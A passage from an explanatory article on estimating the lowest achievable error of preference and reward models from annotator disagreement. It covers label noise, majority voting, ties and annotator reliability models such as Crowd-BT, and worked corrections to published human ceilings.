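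The 76.4% is misleading because choosing pairs with a clear majority also selects pairs whose votes agreed by chance. If "clear" meant at least 11 votes out of 15, listeners flipping coins would still produce a figure of 76%. The half-panel result suggests a much lower limit on accuracy. If every pair were equally contested, 53% agreement between the halves would imply a true split of about 56 to 44, so the best possible predictor of one listener's answer would be right about 56% of the time.

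A model can do poorly for reasons other than noise in the human ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street images looked. Disagreement between raters limited a model's possible correlation with the ratings to 0.737, but the classifier reached only 0.262. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation came from the classifier. These figures are correlations with ratings, so they can't be converted into an error rate on comparisons.

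### Borrowing information from other pairs

Five answers say little about a single pair, but thousands of pairs together show how choice probabilities vary. Inoshita's method for yes-or-no labels assumes that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to the vote counts. In pairwise comparisons, it is arbitrary which item is called A, so the curve should be symmetric. A symmetric beta distribution has one parameter, α, which follows from the agreement rate:

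α = (1 − a)/(2a − 1)

error floor = 1/2 − Γ(α + 1/2)/(2√π Γ(α + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, available in most spreadsheets and statistical software. At 73% agreement, α is 0.587 and the floor is 19.7%.

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement on the Reddit summaries from a smaller model was 68.6%, which gives a minimum error of 23.3% under the formula. The reward model's error was 29.2%, so it probably had some room to improve. But the estimated minimum depends on the assumed curve, and two labels per pair aren't enough to test that assumption. With four or more labels per pair, the curve also predicts how often each split of votes should occur, and researchers can compare those predictions with the actual counts.

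Inoshita tested a more flexible version, a mixture of several such curves, on simulated data with seven possible answers and a true minimum error of 26.1%. The equivalent of the average minority share underestimated this error by 7.2 points with three labels per item and by 4.4 points with five. The mixture was off by 0.1 points with three labels and 0.3 with five. The test favoured the mixture because the simulated probabilities came from the family of curves that the method assumes. Even so, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 75 of 100 simulations with three labels and 89 with five.

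On real emotion labels, with about three annotators per text, estimates of the minimum error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the estimator. A standard classifier's error was 38.8%, so as much as 13 points of it, or none, could be avoidable. Inoshita's firmest conclusion was that at least a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

Ushio and colleagues instead use a rough score for each item, such as a language model's stated confidence, and one fresh label from the target annotators. For comparisons, the score could be the share of crowdworkers who chose A, and the fresh label could be one expert's answer. Their method, isotonic calibration, sorts the pairs by score and finds the probabilities that best fit the experts' answers, under the constraint that the probabilities never decrease as the score rises. The estimate is the average, over all pairs, of the smaller of each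 probability and its complement. It converges to the true minimum error if the scores put the pairs in the right order, even if they are far from the true probabilities.

Calibrated scores can still overestimate the minimum error. Suppose that annotators are unanimous on every pair and choose A in half of them. A score of 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but it implies a minimum error of 50% when the true minimum is zero. A milder form of this problem arises if crowdworkers and experts disagree about which pairs are clear. The method then measures the lowest error achievable from the crowdworkers' vote shares alone, which may be well above the lowest error achievable from the items themselves.

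### The ceilings reported for TASTE

Zhu and colleagues report a "single-rater" ceiling of 74.1% for TASTE, the dataset in which panels of five designers compared AI-generated images. They describe it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. The result is one minus the average minority share, which is the biased estimate described above.

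The published vote shares are enough to correct it. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. On unanimous pairs, each designer agrees with the other four. On four-to-one pairs, four of the five do, so the score is 80%, as in the original formula. On three-to-two pairs, each designer in the majority sees the other four tied and gets half credit, while each designer in the minority is outvoted three to one and gets none. The score there is 30%, where the formula gives 60%. Altogether,

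0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.602.

One designer therefore agrees with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' best model matched the majority of all five on 61.1% of pairs, which they describe as about 13 points below the human ceiling. Almost all of that gap comes from counting each designer's own vote in the majority they are compared with.

The two percentages are still measured against slightly different targets, since a majority of five is less noisy than a majority of four. The vote shares also allow a fairer comparison. Applying the counting rule for five answers to them shows that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs. The average rank correlation between designers, 0.152 across the nine criteria, gives the same figure. With that agreement rate, the best possible accuracy on one designer's answers is between 57.6% and 69.5%.

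Five votes per pair narrow the range for the best possible accuracy to between 63.3% and 68.5%. At the low end, 53% of pairs would be evenly split and the rest would split 79 to 21. At the high end, 4% would be unanimous and the rest would split 67 to 33. Both distributions reproduce the observed vote shares, and every other distribution that does so gives a best accuracy within this range. The symmetric beta curve gives 66.2% and predicts vote shares within half a point of the observed ones. All these figures treat the five designers as a random sample from a larger pool, and sampling error could move them by a point or two.

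The table compares the model, a designer from outside the panel and the best possible predictor on the same measure. The model's accuracy at predicting a single designer's judgements can be calculated from its published accuracy at each level of agreement.

| Predictor | Matches one designer's answer | Matches the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' best model | 55.8% | 61.1% |
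| A designer from outside the panel | 57.6% | about 62% |
| The best possible predictor | 63.3% to 68.5% | 70.0% to 80.8% |

So the model is nearly as good as another designer, but well short of what is possible. Zhu and colleagues are right that it could improve substantially, although their human ceiling isn't evidence for this.

Their second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes a predictor that is always right about unanimous and four-to-one votes and is right half the time about three-to-two votes. A predictor can exceed this ceiling by picking the more popular item, because the majority is still more likely to favour that item in a three-to-two vote. The trained model matched the majority on 60.2% of these votes. If most pairs split 67 to 33, the best possible accuracy against the panel's majority is 80.8%. The ceiling can also be too high, because evenly split pairs sometimes produce four-to-one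 votes by chance, and no predictor can do better than chance on those.

Both ceilings would be too high if designers voted at random. If every designer flipped a coin, 6.25% of votes would be unanimous, 31.25% would split four to one and 62.5% would split three to two. Each ceiling would then be 68.75%, although no predictor could be right more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues' table of reference values gives 62.5% for the average majority share under random voting, but the probabilities in their appendix give 68.75%.

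### Reading accuracy when test labels are wrong

Sometimes a comparison has a correct answer and the test labels contain mistakes. Suppose a share ε of the labels have flipped at random. A model agrees with a label if the model is right and the label hasn't flipped, or if the model is wrong and the label has. So

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy.

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%, and a model that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 3 because flipping a fraction ε of labels at random multiplies every difference in accuracy between models by 1 − 2ε. Detecting the smaller difference takes nearly three times as many test pairs.

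If the flip rate ε is known, subtracting ε from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers the true accuracy. Here ε is the fraction of answers that actually change. Replacing 20% of the answers with coin flips changes only half of them, so ε is 10%. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) derives a more general version for the minimum error, in which some answers can be more likely to flip than others.

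Real labelling mistakes probably cluster on difficult pairs, in which case the simple formula fails. Suppose the wrong labels all fall on the hardest 40% of pairs, where half of the labels are wrong. The overall flip rate is still 20%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 80% if all its mistakes are on those hard pairs, and 70% if none are. Two models that differ only on the hard pairs will get the same score on average.

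When preferences have no correct answer, the formula gives how often the model picks the more popular item, provided every pair has the same split. If each pair splits 80 to 20, a measured accuracy of 74% means the model picks the more popular item on 90% of pairs. Of its 26% error, 20 percentage points are unavoidable and 6 come from picking the less popular item on the other 10% of pairs.

Flipping labels at random can also test estimators of the floor. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels raises a floor F to ε + (1 − 2ε)F, and a good estimate should rise to match. If annotators are unanimous on every pair, flipping 20% of the answers should raise the estimate from zero to 20%, but with three answers per pair, the average minority share rises only to 16%. Ushio and colleagues ran a test like this on six classification datasets. Isotonic calibration did well on most of them, while some other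 calibration methods did well on one dataset and badly on another.

### Errors below the estimated floor

If a model's measured error is below the average minority share by more than chance allows, that is a strong sign that something is wrong, because the share usually underestimates the minimum error. An estimate from split annotators is usually too high, so a good model can have a lower error without any fault in the data.

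An image classifier's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell below the minimum that Ishida and colleagues had estimated. To check whether leaked test answers or overfitting to the test set explained this, they tested the classifier on a version of the test set without duplicates of the training images, and then on a newly collected test set. The error rose in both tests but remained below the estimate, so overfitting couldn't fully explain the result.

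Ishida and colleagues found a better explanation in how the two sets of labels were collected. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the photographs, and other people then checked those labels. The estimated floor came from about 50 new annotators per image, who had to choose a category after seeing only a small, blurry version. Those annotators were less certain, which raised the estimate. When tested on labels drawn from the new annotators' answers, the classifier had an error rate at or slightly above the estimated floor.

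The same check works for comparisons. If the minimum error is estimated from crowdworkers' answers but the test answers come from experts, scoring the model on new answers from the crowdworkers shows whether the mismatch between the two groups is responsible.

The accuracy ceiling must also be estimated for the same target the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 78% on TASTE is very likely a sign of leakage or faulty labels. If the target is the majority answer of the five designers, a perfect predictor might legitimately reach 80.8%, so 79% would deserve a check but wouldn't prove a fault. If the target is one designer's answer, even 72% on a large test set would be implausibly high.

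## What extra labels, filtering and richer models do to the error

A model's held-out error can fall because the model predicts the same answers better, or because researchers have changed the answers it is tested on. More training data can improve prediction, and so can including the annotator's identity as an input. Majority voting and removing contested pairs from the test set mostly change the answers, so error rates from before and after either change aren't comparable.

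### More training pairs

Extra training pairs reduce the error that comes from limited data, but they don't lower the error floor. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four public preference datasets. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose with each doubling of the data. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, where they averaged 2.4% to 4.7%. Larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often didn't help, and in one comparison 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Extra pairs therefore help most when they resemble the pairs in the test.

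In a simulation, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*) found that training can still succeed when the floor is high. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. In the noiseless version, the label always favoured the response with the higher score. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability for the two scores, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values.

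That 33.6% is also an estimate of the error floor for the noisy labels. A label drawn this way differs from the noiseless one with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is the lowest possible error on that pair, so even the large model that generated the labels would mispredict about a third of them.

Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the large model scored its picks. The improvement over a randomly chosen response grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without noise. On that curve, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about a quarter less than doubling it from 600 to 1,200.

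The curve fitted slightly less well with noisy labels. For the smallest model, it accounted for 95.1% of the variation, compared with 99.2% without noise. These percentages describe how closely the growth followed the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen responses instead of held-out error, but it shows that a model whose test error can't go below about a third may still be getting better at choosing responses.

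### Random slips and systematic bias

Random slips leave the best prediction unchanged as long as they flip fewer than half of the answers. If a share ε of answers flip at random, the choice probability p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the margin shrinks from m to (1 − 2ε)m but keeps its sign. With 30% of answers flipped, an 80 to 20 split becomes 62 to 38. A model with enough data will still pick the favourite, but the number of answers needed to identify it grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 6.25 when ε is 30%.

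Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in each of their four datasets and trained models of several sizes on the altered data. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers called the datasets extremely robust to noise. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean an accuracy of 55%, so the model would have lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4% would mean an accuracy of 67%.

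The flips also moved the models' predicted probabilities towards one half, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-generated preferences, this reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. The models trained on the original labels were probably overconfident, and the noise happened to reduce their overconfidence.

Systematic bias can change which response most annotators choose. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the shorter of two responses, but one annotator in five is in a hurry and always clicks the longer one. The shorter response now gets only 0.8 × 55%, or 44%, of the answers. More data from these annotators will only make a model more certain that the longer response is better. Testing the model on held-out answers from the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because predicting the longer response gives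 the lowest possible error on those answers.

### Majority labels from a panel

Using a panel's majority answer instead of a single answer reduces the lowest possible error, often by a lot. The table shows this minimum for one pair with panels of different sizes.

| Split in the pool | One answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
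| 60 to 40 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 70 to 30 | 30.0% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 80 to 20 | 20.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |

The best prediction is the same in every column of a given row. A model that picks the more popular item in an 80 to 20 split has an error of 20% when scored on single answers and 5.8% when scored on the majority of five. The chance that the next user will disagree with the model is 20% in both cases.

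Training on majority labels also makes the model underestimate the minority's share. With the same 80 to 20 split, a model that learns the probabilities of five-person majority labels will give the popular item 94% instead of 80%. In a Bradley–Terry model, the score difference doubles from 1.39 to 2.79. This may explain part of the result in *Diverging Preferences*, where reward models trained on majority labels were more confident than those trained on individual answers. If the 20% are a group with consistent preferences, the model will give their choice only 6%, as if it were an occasional labelling mistake.

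A reward model can be trained to reflect the share of people who prefer each response instead of the majority's verdict. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this without collecting new human answers. They asked a language model to judge each training pair ten times and measured how lopsided its answers were. They then trained their reward model to separate the two responses' scores by a wider margin when the answers agreed.

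To test the method, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with a single correct answer it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The gain is small for so few pairs, and results varied between datasets. The correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM but fell from 0.677 to 0.637 on WebGPT. The annotators were also guessing at other people's preferences, so the test doesn't show whether the predictions came closer to real vote shares.

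### More pairs or more answers per pair

A budget of 3,000 answers can cover 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for a test set used to find the more accurate of two classifiers, it is best to label as many examples as possible once each. Researchers commonly collect several labels per example instead and combine them by majority vote. A model that predicts which of two items an annotator prefers is a classifier of this kind.

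By a rough calculation, a fixed number of answers distinguishes two models better when each answer labels a different pair than when every three answers form one majority label. Suppose every pair has the same margin m (0.4 for a 70 to 30 split), and one model picks the more popular item more often than the other. With single answers, the measured gap in accuracy between the models is m times the true gap. A majority of three raises that factor to (3m − m³)/2, which is never more than 1.5 times m. But single answers cover three times as many pairs, which reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. At a 70 to 30 split, the measured gap is therefore about 22% larger relative to its random error with 3,000 single answers than with 1,000 majority labels.

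The evidence on training is more mixed. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained classifiers on noisy labels to compare poker hands and recognise handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more valuable than adding new ones, because too many wrong labels damaged the classifier. Neither task involves human preferences, so it is unclear at what level of noise, if any, reward models would benefit from repeated labels.

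There are two reasons to expect that one answer per pair is often enough for preference data. First, most of Shen and colleagues' models lost little accuracy until they had flipped 30% to 40% of labels, on top of any disagreement already in the data. Second, noise can average out across different pairs. In one of their proofs, Aouad and colleagues compare every response in a set with every other response once and score each by its share of wins. As the set grows, the response with the most wins comes close to the best one, because each response is compared with many others.

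This second reason depends on having many comparisons that involve the same response, or a model that can recognise similar responses. In a dataset with two responses per prompt, only the model can link comparisons from different prompts. If every pair has only one answer, researchers can't estimate the agreement rate or the floor. Collecting repeated answers on a small random subset, as Stiennon and colleagues did, makes both estimates possible without spending the whole budget on repeats.

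### Removing pairs and annotators

Filtering the test set lowers the measured error even if the model stays the same. Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs in a test set and 60 to 40 on the other half. A model that always picks the more popular item has an error of 25%. If researchers then ask three annotators about each pair and keep only the pairs on which all three agree, about half of the pairs remain, and 72% of those are 90-to-10 pairs.

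If the researchers score the model against the unanimous answers, its error falls to 6.4%, but if they score it against new annotators' answers on the same pairs, the error falls only to 18.3%. So about 7 points of the drop come from removing hard pairs, and the other 12 come from choosing answers that happened to agree.

Filtering only the training data is a fairer test, because the target stays the same. The benefit then depends on whether the discarded answers contained useful information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models rated the strength of each preference on four levels, and that the developers merged the top two levels and discarded the other two. Such a filter removes many random answers, but also many that reflect a weak but real preference. Stiennon and colleagues found no improvement when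 they discarded uncertain answers.

Researchers can also select pairs by their content, without looking at the annotators' judgements. Shen and colleagues trained models only on pairs whose two responses were clearly different by a measure of text similarity. For the same number of pairs, this often improved the accuracy of a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

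Removing inconsistent annotators is safe only if their answers are random. Suppose 70% of the pool are consistent annotators, of whom 55% prefer A, and the other 30% answer at random. A's overall share is 53.5%, and removing the random annotators raises it to 55%, so A wins either way. But if the inconsistent annotators choose B 65% of the time, A's overall share is 49%, and removing them changes the winner from B to A. The filter that changed 18.6% of majority verdicts in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues may have removed some annotators who answered at random and some who leaned towards one option.

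### Ties and strength ratings

When annotators must pick a winner, a strong preference and a near-toss-up produce the same answer. A strength rating distinguishes them, which gives the model a less noisy label for the same pair. Liu and colleagues let a label take values between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and assume that labels for a pair are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A, a forced-choice label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same average, but its variance is only 0.06.

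To test whether this helps, the researchers used a large reward model to generate labels with different numbers of levels. They trained two small models, Llama with one billion parameters and Gemma with two billion, on each set of labels. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
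|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, going from two levels to five added 4.3 points for Llama and 3.5 for Gemma, and most of the gain came from adding a tie. On pairs from the dataset used for training, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Finer labels therefore seem to help a model most on unfamiliar material. But the labels were simulated, so they were guaranteed to meet the assumption that labels are right on average. Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" in the instructions to mean that 75% of people would agree, but human annotators may not use it that way.

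A second experiment fixed the number of training examples and varied the share of ties from none to all. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with none. Log loss improved much more, falling from 1.04 to between 0.33 and 0.53 for Llama. The ties probably helped mainly by keeping the model from being overconfident. With only ties, accuracy collapsed, since a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

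Other methods build preference strength into the training objective. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three that require developers to choose numbers by hand. Llama 2's developers required a larger score difference for stronger preferences. Another method gives strong preferences more weight, and the third treats each level of preference as a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for the weakest preference.

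Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the model learn thresholds on the score difference. Suppose the thresholds are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A's score is 1 higher than B's. In the logistic version of the model, an annotator calls A much better with probability 27%, A slightly better with 35%, a tie with 20%, B slightly better with 14% and B much better with 5%. If annotators rarely use the top level, the model learns a higher threshold for it.

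In the reported results, about 85% of predicted strengths on held-out data were within one level of the annotator's answer. Two neighbouring levels can correspond to different winners, or one can be a tie, so this figure doesn't measure held-out error as defined here.

Offering a tie can also change which answers the model is tested on. Suppose 20% of annotators have no preference on a pair, and 80% of the rest prefer A. If everyone must choose and the indifferent annotators flip coins, A gets 74% of the answers and the floor is 26%. If they can call a tie and the researchers drop ties from the test set, the floor falls to 20%, even though neither the annotators' preferences nor the model has changed.

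### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, even if some of them click at random. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each annotator's reliability together with the items' scores. Annotator k has a parameter η, the probability that the annotator's answer agrees with the true preference. The probability that this annotator picks A over B is

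η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A),

where both probabilities on the right come from the Bradley–Terry model.

If the scores imply that A beats B 80% of the time, an annotator with η = 0.9 picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. An annotator with η = 0.5 picks A half the time on every pair, so their answers have no effect on the scores. An annotator with η = 0.1 picks A only 26% of the time, so an answer of B from them is evidence for A.

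The algorithm starts by setting η = 1 for every annotator and fitting the scores. This first fit is ordinary Bradley–Terry, except that each item also gets one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an extra item with a fixed score. Without these, the scores can grow without bound when one group of items has never lost to another.

The algorithm then holds the scores fixed and chooses the η for each annotator that makes that person's answers most probable. Pairs with very different scores are the most informative about reliability, and close pairs add little. If an annotator picks the higher-scoring item on 90 out of 100 pairs with very different scores, η will be close to 0.9.

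The algorithm then holds the reliabilities fixed and refits the scores. When two items have equal scores, each answer moves them apart in proportion to 2η − 1, so an answer from someone with η = 0.75 counts half as much as one from a perfect annotator. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

The starting values matter because the model fits the data equally well if every score is reversed and every η is replaced by 1 − η. Starting with everyone at η = 1 steers the algorithm towards the solution in which most annotators are right. Chen and colleagues recommend this start as long as annotators are on average better than random. If they aren't, researchers can set the starting values from a few pairs with known answers. Chen and colleagues suggest such pairs only for this case, although Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe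 them as a requirement of the method.

Chen and colleagues also used the model to decide which annotator to ask about which pair. Their procedure balances two aims, checking annotators on pairs whose answer is already clear and collecting answers on uncertain pairs. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the total labelling cost, where accuracy means agreement with a reference ranking, not with annotators' held-out answers.

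Weighting annotators by reliability can reverse a majority vote. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) estimates how often each annotator flips the true answer and combines this with information about the items. Suppose the item information favors neither A nor B, one annotator who flips 10% of answers picks A, and two who flip 30% pick B. The first annotator's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two answers together give odds of 5.4 to 1 for B. A is therefore the better item with probability 62%, despite losing the vote.

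Shejole and colleagues instead multiply the score difference by the annotator's reliability, which implies a different pattern of mistakes from Crowd-BT. When two items' scores differ by 1, a Crowd-BT annotator with η = 0.75 and an annotator with a multiplier of 0.5 both pick the better item about 62% of the time. When the scores differ by 6, the Crowd-BT annotator still errs on 25% of answers, as a careless clicker would, while the other annotator errs on only 5%, like someone who struggles only with close pairs. Shejole and colleagues report that their method outperformed several others and coped well with large numbers of random and hostile annotators.

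Two models account for systematic bias. Factor-BT assumes that an annotator sometimes answers based on an irrelevant feature, such as an item's position on the screen. BARP gives each annotator a bias for or against a particular group of items. Both remove the bias when estimating scores, so their rankings may predict the annotators' actual answers less well than rankings from a model that leaves it in.

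These reliability models all assume one correct ranking. Suppose 70% of annotators always follow one ranking and the other 30% always follow its reverse. Crowd-BT would give the first group an η of about 1 and the second an η of about 0. Researchers who keep the η values and know who is answering can predict both groups perfectly. With only the scores, they would still get 30% of individual answers wrong, and the model would have used the minority's answers as evidence for the majority's ranking. An annotator whose ranking is unrelated to everyone else's would get an η of about one half, and the model would ignore their answers.

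### Predicting each annotator's own answers

A model that learns individual preferences still predicts a particular annotator's answer, but it has more information, so it can remove error that comes from persistent disagreement. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators pick A with probability 0.9 and the other 30% pick it with probability 0.1. Suppose the model has seen the annotator answer other pairs that depend on the same preference, with the same probabilities.

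| Earlier answers from the annotator | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| 1 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% |
| 3 | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% |

A single earlier answer removes two thirds of the avoidable error. The last 10% comes from momentary variation, and more answers can't remove it. Real preferences involve more than one trait, so a real model would need many more answers, and the earlier pairs would have to be relevant to the new one. The possible gain also depends on how much of the disagreement is persistent, so it should be larger for choices like those in the kidney study than for judgements like those in the translation campaigns.

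Personal models can also remove some of the error from majority cycles. If three groups of annotators have Condorcet's three rankings, a separate set of scores for each group reproduces every answer, which a single set for everyone can't do. Fitting a person whose own choices form a cycle would still require a model that permits cycles.

Recent results suggest that information about a person helps models predict that person's choices, though the size of the gain is uncertain. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which of five actions they would like a robot to take in each of 1,800 scenes. The participants had filled in a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality and attitude to robots. The researchers gave 18 existing models each scene with and without details from the participant's questionnaire. They scored the predictions from 0 to 100 by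 how well the predicted set of actions matched the person's choices and whether it included at least one of them. Thirteen of the models scored between 5.9 and 16.8 points higher with the personal details.

These gains are probably overstated. For each combination of person and model, the researchers reported whichever selection of personal details worked best, and some selections would do well by chance. They also chose the ten participants from a group of 20 because their questionnaire answers differed most, which makes personal information more likely to help. Even so, one model's score fell slightly for two participants, and another's fell for one. The models chose among five actions and weren't reward models trained on comparisons, so the gains can't be read as a reduction in held-out error.

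To measure that reduction, researchers would need to train a reward model with and without annotator identities and test both versions on the same held-out answers. The result would depend on whose answers they hold out. A model with identities can use what it has learned about people in the training data to predict their new answers. When the test set contains only new people, as when Ouyang and colleagues left out one group of contractors at a time, the model has no earlier answers from them, so its error floor is the same as that of a model without identities until those people have answered a few questions.
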